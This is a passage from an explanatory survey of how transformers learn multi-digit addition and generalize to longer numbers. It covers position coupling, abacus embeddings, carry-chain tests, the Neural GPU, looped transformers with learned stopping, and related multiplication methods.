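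These networks had identifiable parts for adding and carrying, but Kruthoff notes that they didn't generalize to longer numbers without some further training on longer sums. A network can therefore handle carries correctly at the lengths it trained on and still fail to find the right columns at a new length.

| Network | Order of the answer | Source of the carry | Evidence about the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
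| Cho and colleagues | Units first | The column just completed, including its answer digit | Attention maps |
| Quirke and Barez | Highest digit first | The next two lower columns | Attention maps, switching off heads |
| Kruthoff | All at once | Lower columns, through a second layer | Switching off heads and neurons |
| Quirke and colleagues | Highest digit first | All lower columns | Switching off components, swapping activations |

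### What an intervention on a coupled network could show

A brief search found no study that intervened on the internal activations of a network with position coupling or abacus embeddings. The most thoroughly tested carry circuits are therefore in networks with ordinary positional encodings. Evidence about how the networks that handle much longer numbers add them comes mainly from their accuracy and from Cho and colleagues' attention maps.

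An experiment could compare 653 + 49 with 603 + 4. The tens digit of the answer is 0 in both sums, but only the first sum carries into the hundreds. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit of 653 + 49, an experimenter could replace the second head's output with its output from 603 + 4. If that head provides the carry, the hundreds digit should change from 7 to 6. The reverse swap should change the hundreds digit of 603 + 4 from 6 to 7.

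This would apply the intervention test for an algorithm. Repeating the swap in low and high columns of a 200-digit sum would also test whether the model uses the same rule in every column. If it does, the same change in the carry should have the same effect in each.

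## Does accuracy on longer numbers show that an algorithm was learned?

Without an experiment that alters the carry inside a network with position coupling or abacus embeddings, the case that these networks have learned an algorithm rests largely on how well they add longer numbers. The argument runs:

1. Heuristics fitted to short sums fail on much longer ones.
2. These networks succeed on much longer ones.
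3. So they have learned a general procedure.

Researchers often use accuracy on longer inputs to judge what a model has learned. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues treat it as an indication of whether the model has learned the correct algorithm, and Cho and colleagues treat failure as evidence that the model doesn't understand the structure of its task.

### The argument at its strongest

The strongest argument that an algorithm was learned is that neither memorized sums nor lucky guesses can explain correct 200-digit answers. In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 30 digits, so training never corrected how those networks handled column 150. Whatever a network does there must come from what it learned on much shorter sums. The parts of the network that learned to add in low columns must therefore also work in high ones.

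Zhou, Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with counting. Their model receives two whole numbers and has to write every number from the first to the second. A short program can do this by stopping if the latest number equals the second one and otherwise writing the next number. The same program works for counts of any length, so a network that learned it from short counts could also produce long ones. Networks trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect up to 150, and the researchers found some evidence that the networks followed this program.

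Accuracy on longer numbers is good evidence that a network reuses one rule across columns, but weaker evidence that the rule is correct, because the network could apply the same slightly wrong rule in every column.

### A heuristic that survives long sums

Some heuristics, such as looking for matching digits a fixed distance back, fail on longer numbers. But a heuristic about carries can work equally well in column 5 and column 150.

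A network could always find the right digits but work out the carry into each column from the operand digits in only the $k$ columns to its right, as if no carry entered the lowest of them. The network that Quirke and Barez studied appears to follow this rule with $k = 2$. In 445 + 555, the rule misses the carry that starts in the units and reaches the thousands.

How often would this rule fail on random sums? The figures that follow are an original calculation, not a published result. The rule makes a mistake only when all $k$ columns add up to 9 and a carry enters the lowest one. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. The probability $p$ of a carry therefore satisfies $p = 0.45 + 0.1p$, which gives $p = 0.5$. The error rate per column is

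$$0.5 \times 0.1^k$$

and the exact match on $n$-digit sums is about $(1 - 0.5 \times 0.1^k)^n$:

| Columns checked ($k$) | 30 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

The true scores are slightly higher than the formula gives (64% instead of 61% for two columns and 100 digits) because the formula treats errors as independent, while errors tend to occur together in the same sums.

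A network that checked four columns would score almost perfectly on 30-digit sums and 99% on 200-digit sums. It would pass the 95% threshold Cho and colleagues used, yet it would get 9999999 + 1 wrong. Heuristics fitted to short sums can therefore score well on much longer ones, at least when the test sums are random.

Random training data also contains few long carry chains. If sums were drawn the way Cho and colleagues drew theirs, only about four in a million would have a carry that passes through six or more columns. A network whose limit was a little shorter than that would make almost no mistakes in training. If it checked only six columns, it would fail on about one random 200-digit sum in 10,000.

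Networks that write the answer in reverse, however, are unlikely to learn this heuristic. Checking $k$ columns requires $2k + 2$ digits, including the two in the new column, while the exact rule described in the previous section needs only five. The one-column version needs four, but it fails on nearly all 100-digit sums. Every longer version needs more digits than the exact rule and is still less reliable. Together with the attention maps from Cho and colleagues' small network, this makes the look-back heuristic improbable in position-coupled networks. It is more plausible in ordinary digit order, where the exact rule isn't available.

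### The Neural GPU

The problem with random tests occurred with an earlier kind of network, the Neural GPU, which applies the same layers more times to longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. They trained it to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on any input they tested, up to 2,000 bits. By the argument above, this result would show that it had learned an algorithm.

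A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested the network on more structured problems. Their addition models got more than 99% of random sums right, even with numbers far longer than those in training. But when a carry had to travel a long way, the models typically failed after about 20 places in binary, and most became unreliable after 6 in decimal. A carry travels $k$ places with probability about $2^{-k}$ in binary and $10^{-k}$ in decimal, so in both cases the models failed on carries that occur about once in a million in random data.

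Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. Models trained on 20-digit numbers could usually carry through 20 digits but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 different random starting points and recorded the number of carries at which its error rate passed 50%:

| Carries at which half the answers were wrong | Share of models |
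|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 94% |
| At least 33 | 5.5% |
| At least 52 | 1% |
| 112 | The best model |

They estimated that it would take about 200 million attempts to find a model that could carry through 1,000 digits.

Models also failed on other structured problems. Some multiplied random 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1%, but often failed at products such as 2 × 2 when each digit had many leading zeros. One model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong. The pairs that failed varied between models trained from different starting points, but all of the models failed on long carries.

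These results show that a model can be nearly perfect on long random sums with a rule that fails on other sums, but they don't show that transformers with position coupling have the same fault. A Neural GPU produces all the digits of its answer at once, so it must move each carry through its internal state. A transformer that writes the units digit first can work out the next carry from digits already in the text.

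### What the addition tests included

The papers on abacus embeddings and position coupling both tested operands of unequal length, but neither reports accuracy by length of carry chain, in its main text or its appendices:

| Work | Operand lengths | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | All combinations up to 100 digits, with 100 random sums each | No separate test |
| Cho and colleagues | Mostly equal, with an extra test of unequal lengths | No separate test |
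| Zhou and colleagues | Equal, with 1,000 random sums per length | Errors compared with and without a carry |

Adding numbers of unequal length mainly tests whether a network can match digits when the numbers end in different places. It is a weaker test of carrying, because most columns in the sum of a 20-digit and a 100-digit number contain only one operand digit and can't start a carry.

Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about as common with a carry as without one, and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle to longer sums. But in 1,000 random 100-digit sums, a carry passes through five or more columns less than once on average, so the comparison mostly covers carries that pass through only a few columns.

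The comparison is still some evidence against the look-back heuristic as described above, whose errors would all be missed carries. It doesn't rule out a version in which the network guesses whenever every column it checks adds up to 9, because that version would make errors of both kinds.

The number of wrong digits also doesn't distinguish a random slip from a limited rule. With $k = 3$, nearly 90% of the look-back heuristic's wrong 100-digit answers would have a single wrong digit, close to the share that Zhou and colleagues found. This is because a second digit goes wrong only if the next column also adds up to 9 or a separate chain causes another error. Zhou and colleagues also found that errors were spread fairly evenly along the answer, as they would be with the heuristic. A better test would be to check whether wrong digits tend to follow runs of columns that each add up to 9.

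### Tests built around carries

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) contains the clearest test of carry chains. Its models trained first on sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to longer sums of up to 19 digits. The test set contained at least 500 sums for each maximum carry length. Models that wrote reversed answers stayed nearly perfect even with 20 carries in a row. In ordinary digit order, accuracy fell to 80% for the longest chains.

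Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found a similar contrast with index hints. On 50-digit sums with hard carries, their models stayed accurate when the answers were reversed but failed when they were in ordinary order. These results suggest that reversing the answers makes long carry chains manageable, as the five-digit rule predicts. They are indirect evidence about position coupling and abacus embeddings, which also reverse the answers but use different labels.

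Related arithmetic also gets harder when carries depend on one another. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) studied networks that learned to calculate $3n + 1$ in different number bases. The task was easier in bases divisible by 3, where a column's outgoing carry never depends on its incoming one. When the task changed to $5n + 1$, the bases divisible by 5 were easier instead. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd inputs fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

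A carry test can easily measure the wrong thing:

- **Many carries don't make a long chain.** *Shattered Compositionality* includes a hard-carry test with sums such as 999 + 999, in which every column carries. But each column produces its carry without help, so even a network that checked one column would get the sum right. The models in that work stayed generally accurate on the test.
- **Random long sums nearly always contain several carries.** Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, found that almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row. More than 98% of random 20-digit sums meet this description, so it would tell us little about such sums. It is more informative that larger numbers of carries made no further difference.
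- **A row of 9s can give the answer away.** Dalton tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B, which scored 96.8% to 100% when a carry passed through every column. They scored only 65.6% to 73.8% on sums whose digits suggested a long carry chain but didn't form one. A model that treated a row of 9s as a sign of a carry would show the same pattern.
- **Long chains produce repeated digits.** The answer is 0 in every column through which a carry passes. McLeish and colleagues suspect that writing the same token many times caused errors in their alignment task with strings of 0s and 1s, so a failure on 9999999 + 1 might have nothing to do with carries.

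Matched pairs of sums would avoid most of these problems. Suppose a 200-digit sum contains 50 adjacent columns that each add up to 9, from varied pairs such as 4 + 5 and 7 + 2. A carry enters the lowest of these columns in one version but not in the other. The correct answer has 50 zeros there with the carry and 50 nines without it, so both versions require the network to repeat a digit. If the network follows the five-digit rule, it should do equally well on both, and about as well with 100 such columns as with 5. If it uses the look-back heuristic, it would give the same digits for both versions once it got far enough into the run.

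Shintani used a similar principle on a small scale. Some tests changed the layout by writing the same small numbers with more digits. Others used sums that carry into the hundreds, such as 289 + 173, or sums that don't, such as 241 + 320.

### Success within limits

Even the best of these networks make occasional mistakes on longer numbers, so the claim that they succeed also needs qualification. If errors are independent, 95% exact match on 200-digit sums means about one wrong digit in 3,900. The look-back heuristic with $k = 3$ isn't much worse, at one in 2,000.

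Zhou, Bradley and colleagues don't expect perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths, because training is noisy and computers store numbers with limited precision. They also accept that a model may learn only an approximation of the right program. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the argument harder to test, because accuracy alone can't distinguish an imperfectly executed algorithm from a very good heuristic.

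Accuracy also ends at the last trained position ID, but that limit alone isn't a sign of a wrong rule. The limit doesn't explain why position coupling did poorly on 500-digit sums after training on up to 40 or 80 digits, because those networks had enough position IDs. If they confused the labels of distant columns, they may have learned a general carry rule but not a general way to find digits, and adding long numbers requires both.

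### Alignment from outside, carries in the text

Suppose a network with position coupling passed every carry test. It would still be unclear how much of the procedure the network had learned, because other parts of the system do some of the work. People who add on paper also rely on outside help, so it is useful to compare the two:

| Part of the procedure | Person with paper | Network with position coupling |
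|---|---|---|
| Lining up the digits | The person | A labelling program |
| Starting with the units | The person, as taught | Researchers, through the reversed format |
| Adding a column and finding the carry | The person | The network |
| Keeping earlier results | The paper | The text |
| Moving to the next column | The person | A program supplies the next ID, and the network finds its digits |

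The objection about carries is that the network never has to keep one, because the answer so far contains the information and the network does the same small calculation for each digit. The repetition also comes from outside the network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a loop of arbitrary length by itself. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues point out that writing one token at a time gives it an "outer-loop", since the model runs again for every digit.

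If this objection showed that the system doesn't carry out an algorithm, it would also show that people don't when they add on paper. A person adding two 200-digit numbers also repeats a small calculation and relies on written digits. Few people could do the sum in their heads, but we still say they can add. The network also writes the digits it later uses, and it has to learn how to recover the carry from them. It seems fair to count the written answer as part of how the network adds.

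A more serious objection is that the positional encoding aligns the digits for the model. McLeish and colleagues note that people also begin long addition by aligning digits of equal place value, but people do this themselves. A child who could add only when someone else had arranged the numbers in columns would have learned only part of the method. Cho and colleagues say openly that they aim to build the known structure of a task into a transformer.

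The idea of aligning digits by column is older than position coupling. In 2016, Price and colleagues trained small Neural GPUs on the same addition problems in three layouts. Training succeeded most often when the two numbers were stacked with their columns aligned. Numbers written one after the other were harder, especially without zeros padding them to the same length.

A program had already matched the digits into columns, which removed what Zhou and colleagues consider the main obstacle to adding longer numbers. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network learned to add matched columns better than it supports the broader claim that the network "learned to add". Even the narrower claim is uncertain for carry chains much longer than those in training.

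An experimenter could test whether the network uses position IDs to align digits by shifting the IDs in one number. In 653 + 49, abacus embeddings normally give the 3 and the 9 the same ID. Raising both IDs in 49 by one would match the 9 with the tens digit of 653 and the 4 with the hundreds digit. A network that adds digits with matching IDs should then output 1143, which is 653 + 490. If it output 702, the sum of the original numbers, it would be using some other information to align the digits.

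## Can a model find the alignment without being given it?

With position coupling and abacus embeddings, a program matches the digits before the network processes them. Several teams have tried to get the same generalization with less help. Some repeat the network's layers, some reuse alignment learned from short sums or other tasks, and one replaces positions with a running state. All of these approaches still depend on some structure that people supplied.

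### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary 16-layer transformer has a separate set of parameters for each layer, whereas a looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same parameters. This suits addition, because the schoolbook method also repeats one step, and the network can run more passes on a longer sum without adding parameters.

The original question can fade after many passes, which input injection counters by adding the original token vectors back in.

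McLeish and colleagues used both techniques with abacus embeddings and a training method called progressive loss, which combines the error after the full number of passes with the error after a smaller, random number, so the block has to produce useful output at different depths. The combination raised accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%, removing 87% of the errors.

The best 16-layer arrangement ran a block of eight layers twice, rather than a single layer 16 times. It made half as many errors as 16 separate layers with input injection. It had 64 million parameters, compared with 122 million for the separate layers and 12 million for the single repeated layer.

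Looping also helped without abacus embeddings. When the training numbers had up to 40 digits and the network used FIRE or NoPE, the single repeated layer did best on longer sums, despite having about a tenth of the parameters. But abacus embeddings still gave the best results in every arrangement, so looping was not a substitute for them. The looped networks made the same number of passes on every sum, regardless of its length.

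### Matching the number of loops to the length

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) used more loops for longer problems. They used NoPE and input injection, and their network produced the whole answer at once instead of one digit at a time.

They prove that a simple operation, repeated $n+1$ times, can add two $n$-digit binary numbers. Each loop adds the bits in every column without carrying, notes where a carry arises, and moves the carries over by one column. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, it goes like this:

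| Loop | Column sums without carries | Carries, moved one column left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. A carry moves only one column per loop, so a carry that crosses the whole number needs about as many loops as there are digits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers all at once can't add these extra steps.

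The network trains on questions and final answers, without intermediate results. Each example comes with the number of loops it needs, and the network's output is scored only after that many. A four-bit sum has to be right after five loops and a five-bit sum after six, so the same block must work for different numbers of loops. Fan and colleagues expect this to produce steps that the network can keep repeating for longer inputs, and they report that the method improved length generalization on several tasks.

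At test time, an experimenter can supply the loop count or choose the one at which the network's output has the highest confidence. The second option doesn't require knowing the count for a new sum, but training still requires knowing that the task has a step-by-step solution and how the number of steps grows with length.

### Learning when to stop

Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, removed the loop count from the training data as well. Their one-layer network has two attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers and no positional encoding. It adds decimal numbers, writing one digit at a time. It receives no index hints, shared position IDs or information about carries, and the addition problem is supplied only before the first loop.

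The network learns when to stop through a method called PonderNet. After each loop $n$, a small extra component gives a probability $\lambda_n$ of stopping there if the network hasn't stopped already. The probability that it stops at exactly loop $n$ is therefore

$$p(n) = \lambda_n \prod_{s<n} (1-\lambda_s)$$

The training objective weights the error after each loop by this probability, so the network lowers its loss by stopping when its prediction is good. A second term favours stopping early. In testing, the network stops once the total probability of having stopped reaches 0.2. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.2, the total after two loops is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the network stops after the second loop.

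The extrapolation depended on the training length:

| Longest training operand | Over 99% exact match up to | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits | 1.3 |
| 20 digits | 34 digits | 1.7 |
| 40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 |

These lengths refer to the longer operand, and each score is an average over every length of the shorter one. Only one of the 143 length combinations in the 72-digit group has 72 digits in both numbers. The group averaged 99.5%, so if all the errors fell on that combination, its accuracy would be about 28%. The true figure is probably much higher, since errors are unlikely to be so concentrated. Still, the test is easier than one with two equally long numbers, and it doesn't check whether the network ends the answer in the right place.

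Ibrahimli and colleagues also compared sums with no carries, short carries and long carries. The network handled long carries nearly as well as the other sums until it approached the length at which it failed on all three groups. This is some evidence against a rule that looks back only a few columns, although they don't state the minimum length of a long carry.

A control network, also trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, had no learned stopping and always used 40 loops. It learned sums of the trained lengths but did far worse on sums of 21 to 30 digits. This result comes from a single run, whereas the main network's training curves average three. Removing the stopping component also removed the training signal after every loop before the last, so it is unclear from this control whether the main network benefited from stopping at the right time or from having to produce usable answers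 at many depths.

### Later digits take more loops

The network used more loops for later answer digits, and the number kept growing beyond the trained lengths. To find out what happened during those loops, Ibrahimli and colleagues recorded the network's internal state just before each answer digit and made four measurements after every loop:

- whether a linear probe could read which answer digit the network was working on
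- how much probability the network gave to the correct digit
- how much its internal state had changed since the previous loop
- how likely it was to stop

All four measurements indicated the same moment for a given digit, and that moment came later for each successive digit. The position became readable at about the time the correct digit became likely and the internal state changed most, and the probability of stopping rose afterwards. The researchers describe this as a frontier that moves across the answer as the loops go on.

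The five-digit carry rule takes the same amount of work in every column, so it doesn't explain the extra loops. The network may use them to find the right column. In this format, all the numbers are reversed and begin right after a marker or a plus or equals sign. A network could start at the beginning of each number and advance one digit per loop, which would take more loops for later columns. It could also be working out the carries again from the units. The measurements fit either explanation.

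They are also observational, as Ibrahimli and colleagues point out. They show that several quantities change together, but not that the network needs the moving frontier to get the right answer. Testing that would require an intervention, such as replacing the state at the frontier with one from another sum and checking whether the later digits change accordingly.

### How looped networks break down

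Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, carried out interventions of this kind on other tasks. In one task, the model starts from an item in a network of facts and follows a series of relations to another item. The researchers trained two kinds of looped transformer on inputs of up to 12 tokens, which require up to 11 steps. One kind follows the design of Fan and colleagues and keeps the current item at a fixed place in the text. In the other, a frontier moves along the text, much like the one in the addition network.

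In the second kind, replacing the state at one position with the state from another problem often changed the later items as predicted. At position 12, which is beyond the trained depth, the replacement changed the next item to the predicted one in 56% of cases. The frontier therefore does some of the computation in that task. This makes the same account more plausible for addition but doesn't establish it.

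Both designs became unreliable on much longer problems. In the first, the network carried out only 5.5% of steps correctly in a late stretch of 30-token problems. Replacing its state with the state from a matching 20-token problem raised this to 83.6%. The relations to follow were the same in both cases, so most of the failure came from a deteriorated state. In the second design, the highest probability given to the correct item fell from an average of 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16 of 29-step problems.

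Errors also tended to persist, because neither design could reliably go back and repeat a failed step. Accuracy would therefore fall as problems get longer even if the error rate per step stayed constant, and it falls faster if that rate increases.

Another experiment is a reason for caution about probes. In the second design, the network's own output layer could still identify an old intermediate item 97% of the time, but the network could hardly use that item for the next step. Its score on that step fell from 0.65 with a fresh state to 0.04 with an old one.

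Liang and colleagues also found correct answers to long problems without clear signs of the expected intermediate results, mostly in tasks where some steps discard information. In one task, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that fixed number is 50 and a step multiplies by 10, the result depends only on the previous number's remainder when divided by 5, so the network can ignore many differences between earlier results.

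Addition has this property too, because only columns that add up to 9 pass on their incoming carry. A looped network could therefore get most long sums right without following carries from the units upward, so its answers alone wouldn't show that it had used the schoolbook method.

### Extending a learned attention pattern

There are other ways besides looping to reduce the amount of hand-built structure. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) examined the attention weights of networks that could add short numbers. The weights were correct up to the training length, about six digits, and wrong beyond it, which suggested that correcting the attention might be enough to let the networks add longer numbers.

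They first corrected it by hand, restricting attention to a small window and numbering the positions in a repeating cycle, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The repeated numbers cause no confusion as long as the window contains only one of each. With these changes, networks trained on numbers of about six digits added 60-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

Their second method, attention bias calibration, produces the guidance automatically:

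1. Train an ordinary transformer until it adds short numbers almost perfectly.
2. Record its attention weights on some of the training sums.
3. Combine these weights into a pattern and extend it to longer numbers.
4. Use the extended pattern as a bias on the attention scores and train again.

This also reached 100% accuracy at 60 digits, ten times the training length. The test used up to 10,000 random sums at each length. If 100% means no errors, the model is very unlikely to have used a rule that checked only the last four columns for carries, which would have made about 30 mistakes on 10,000 such sums. A rule that checked six columns would have made fewer than one on average.

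The alignment in this method comes from the first network, so nobody has to label the columns. But people still pad the operands with zeros to a fixed length and reverse the answer, so the correct operand digits move one place to the left with every answer digit, and the attention weights follow a regular pattern. The method assumes that this pattern continues at greater lengths. That assumption is correct for addition in this format, but it is information about the task that the network didn't discover.

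### Learning to predict the position IDs

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) keep the shared position IDs but train the network to predict them, a method they call predictive position coupling. With the IDs used earlier for 653 + 49, a network that had just written the tens digit with ID 7 would have to predict ID 6 for the next digit.

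This moves part of the labelling from a program into the network, but the training examples still need correct IDs, so a person must decide which tokens belong together. In addition problems, the answer's IDs count down, so a program can easily supply them. Prediction is probably more useful in tasks where the next ID depends on the input. Golowich and colleagues present the method as a way to apply position coupling to more kinds of task.

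### Learning alignment from longer related tasks

A network might also learn to align long numbers from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer networks with ordinary rotary encoding on sums of up to 16 digits, mixed with related problems of up to 32 digits. One combination split addition into two parts. For 653 + 049, with everything reversed, the three tasks have these answers:

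| Task | Answer | Longest training operand |
|---|---|---|
| Add each column and ignore carries | 2960 | 32 digits |
| Mark the columns that receive a carry | 0110 | 32 digits |
| Full addition | 2070 | 16 digits |

Adding the first two answers column by column, and keeping only the last digit each time, gives the third.

Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When they also trained on the related tasks, the best of five runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on subtraction of up to 32 digits also helped. A longer task that only involved copying the first operand did not help, so seeing longer inputs alone wasn't enough.

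The results varied widely between the five runs, even though all used the same data. Accuracy at 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the lengths of the two kinds of task differed by no more than a factor of two. Transfer was weaker with NoPE than with rotary encoding, although NoPE had done better in earlier tests of length generalization that didn't include related tasks.

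Cai and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by disabling attention heads one at a time. Addition and the related arithmetic tasks tended to depend on the same heads at the points in training where the model could add the longest numbers. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that addition reuses heads that had learned to find matching digits in longer numbers.

Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest length in the related tasks. The network had therefore learned to add at lengths where it had seen only parts of the procedure, but not at entirely new lengths. This doesn't meet the strict definition of length generalization. People had still supplied the alignment, using longer examples of it instead of position labels.

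Training on general text may provide some of the same help. The researchers took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its original training and trained each one on short sums. Later versions did better on longer sums, although the model could hardly add at all before the extra training.

### Carrying a state instead of using positions

Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, adds a second component to the transformer that reads the input in order and keeps a short list of numbers, called a state. Each token $x_t$ has its own matrix, which updates the state:

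$$h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t-1}$$

The attention layers can then use the state, so the network needs no positional encoding.

Two numbers are enough to show how a state can hold a carry. Let (1, 0) mean no carry and (0, 1) mean a carry. There are three kinds of column, each with its own matrix:

| Digits in the column add up to | Matrix | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | No carry leaves |
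| 9 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | The carry stays as it was |
| 10 or more | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | A carry leaves |

In 653 + 49, the column sums are 12, 9 and 6. The state begins at (1, 0), changes to (0, 1) after the units, stays there after the tens and returns to (1, 0) after the hundreds. The same three matrices work in every column, so the rule doesn't depend on length.

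Mohri trained a two-layer network with a four-number state and reports 100% exact match on 1,000-digit sums. The training numbers had 10 to 40 digits according to the text but 20 according to a figure caption, so the test sums were either 25 or 50 times as long as the longest training numbers. An ordinary transformer scored 0% at 100 digits, but it is a weak comparison because it used learned absolute positions.

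This network probably did not find the alignment by itself. The state depends only on the tokens read so far and receives nothing from the attention layers. To update the carry once per column, it would need both digits of that column together. If all of one number came before the other, a state of four values couldn't store 1,000 digits until the matching digits arrived. Mohri describes the task as adding two numbers "digit-by-digit", which suggests that the input digits were already paired by column. If so, the experiment shows that a network can learn to carry over very long distances once the columns are aligned.

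The design also includes knowledge about carries. For addition, Mohri chose matrices whose columns contain no negative numbers and each add up to 1, because such matrices suit switching between a few states. The network learned the values in the matrices from examples.

### Supplied structure and extrapolation

The table compares the main results for decimal addition. The factor is the longest accurate length divided by the longest addition problem in training.

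| Method | Structure supplied | Training length | Accurate up to | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | Shared position IDs, zero-padding, reversed answer | 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.7 |
| Abacus embeddings with looping (McLeish and colleagues) | Digit positions, reversed numbers | 20 digits | 120 digits | 6 |
| Attention bias calibration (Duan and colleagues) | A way to extend attention patterns, zero-padding, reversed answer | About 6 digits | 60 digits | 10 |
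| Longer related tasks (Cai and colleagues) | Related problems of up to 32 digits, reversed numbers | 16 digits | About 32 digits in the best runs | 2 |
| Looping with learned stopping (Ibrahimli and colleagues) | Reversed numbers, a preference for stopping early | 40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 |
| Rational Transductor (Mohri) | A state suited to carries, probably paired digits | 20 or 40 digits | 1,000 digits | 25 or 50 |

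The factors are only a rough guide, because the tests and accuracy thresholds differ. They also depend on the training length. For example, attention bias calibration has a larger factor than position coupling but reached only 60 digits, while position coupling reached 70 after training on ten-digit numbers.

The looped network with learned stopping is the clearest case of a network that finds the columns without labels or longer examples. It also extends length by the smallest factor, two. Ibrahimli and colleagues don't regard this as a fixed limit. They suggest that the preference for early stopping, or a gradual drift in the internal state, may cause the network to fail before it runs out of loops. They could test the first explanation by weakening that preference and training again. The network still depends on people putting the units digit first, which gives every number a fixed starting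 point for finding the columns.

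## Multiplication, many operands, sorting and nested expressions

Two-number addition suits shared position labels unusually well. When the answer is written in reverse, each new digit depends on only five digits in two neighbouring columns, however long the numbers are. In other tasks, the tokens an answer depends on are harder to label or grow in number with the size of the problem. Shared labels help less with these tasks unless people supply more of the procedure for solving them.

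### Tasks that still need only a few tokens

A network copying a string needs to look at one earlier symbol for each symbol it writes. Cho and colleagues used position coupling to train one-layer networks to copy or reverse strings of up to 40 digits, and the networks stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 300. The best networks for adding three numbers had three layers and stayed accurate up to 90 digits after training on 40.

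Subtraction also needs only a few digits per column, but the order of the operands matters, and abacus IDs don't encode it. McLeish and colleagues trained looped networks on an even mix of addition and subtraction with operands of up to 20 digits, and the same networks generalized to much longer numbers on both operations.

Position coupling also works in two dimensions. Cho and colleagues trained networks to take a board with some mines on it and fill each empty cell with the number of mines in the eight cells around it. Each cell had one position ID for its row and one for its column. After training on boards with sides of 5 to 9 cells, the networks got over 98% of 12 × 12 boards and nearly 90% of 14 × 14 boards completely right. A NoPE network failed even on the trained sizes. The rows and columns shared one set of position vectors, and with separate sets the networks generalized only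 to 10 × 10 boards. The researchers have no clear explanation for this difference.

### Multiplying by a two-digit number

When the second factor has two digits, each answer digit still depends on a fixed number of digits, but most of those digits have a different position ID from the answer digit. Cho and colleagues gave the same ID to the units digits of both factors and the answer, and lowered the ID by one for each higher place. A one-layer network couldn't learn even its training problems, but networks with two or more layers, trained on first factors of up to 40 digits, generalized to about 90 digits.

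Their Theorem 6.1 shows how two layers can do it. The proof groups the products of digits by column. In 7595 × 79, for example, the hundreds column gets 5 × 9 (hundreds times units) and 9 × 7 (tens times tens), which add up to 108. The 8 stays in the hundreds column, the 0 goes to the thousands and the 1 to the ten thousands.

| Column | Sum of products | Digits that fall in the column | Check on the previous column | Carry | Digit written |
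|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 | None | 0 | 5 |
| Tens | 9 × 9 + 5 × 7 = 116 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 × 9 + 9 × 7 = 108 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7 × 9 + 5 × 7 = 98 | 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 7 × 7 = 49 | 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 0 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 19 − 0 = 19 | 2 | 6 |

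The answer is 600005. As in addition, the network finds the carry by subtracting the digit it has just written from the previous column's total. The carry can now be 0, 1 or 2. The difference is between −2 and 0 for no carry, 8 and 10 for a carry of 1, and 18 and 20 for a carry of 2, so the three cases never overlap.

To compute each new digit of the answer, the network needs five neighbouring digits of the first factor, both digits of the second factor and the latest answer digit. The five digits are easy to find because their IDs are at fixed distances from the latest answer digit's ID. The second factor's digits are harder to find because their distance from the latest answer digit grows as the answer gets longer.

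The first layer solves this by marking them. In the example, the multiplication and equals signs both have ID 7, one higher than the units digits. One head makes each token attend to signs with an ID one higher than its own, counting the multiplication sign as positive and the equals sign as negative. The units digit of the first factor comes before both signs, so it attends to neither. The units digit of the answer comes after both, so they cancel. Only the 9 in 79 attends to the multiplication sign alone, which marks the 9 as the units digit of the second factor. A second head marks the 7 similarly, and a third marks everything from the multiplication sign onward so the next layer can distinguish the first factor.

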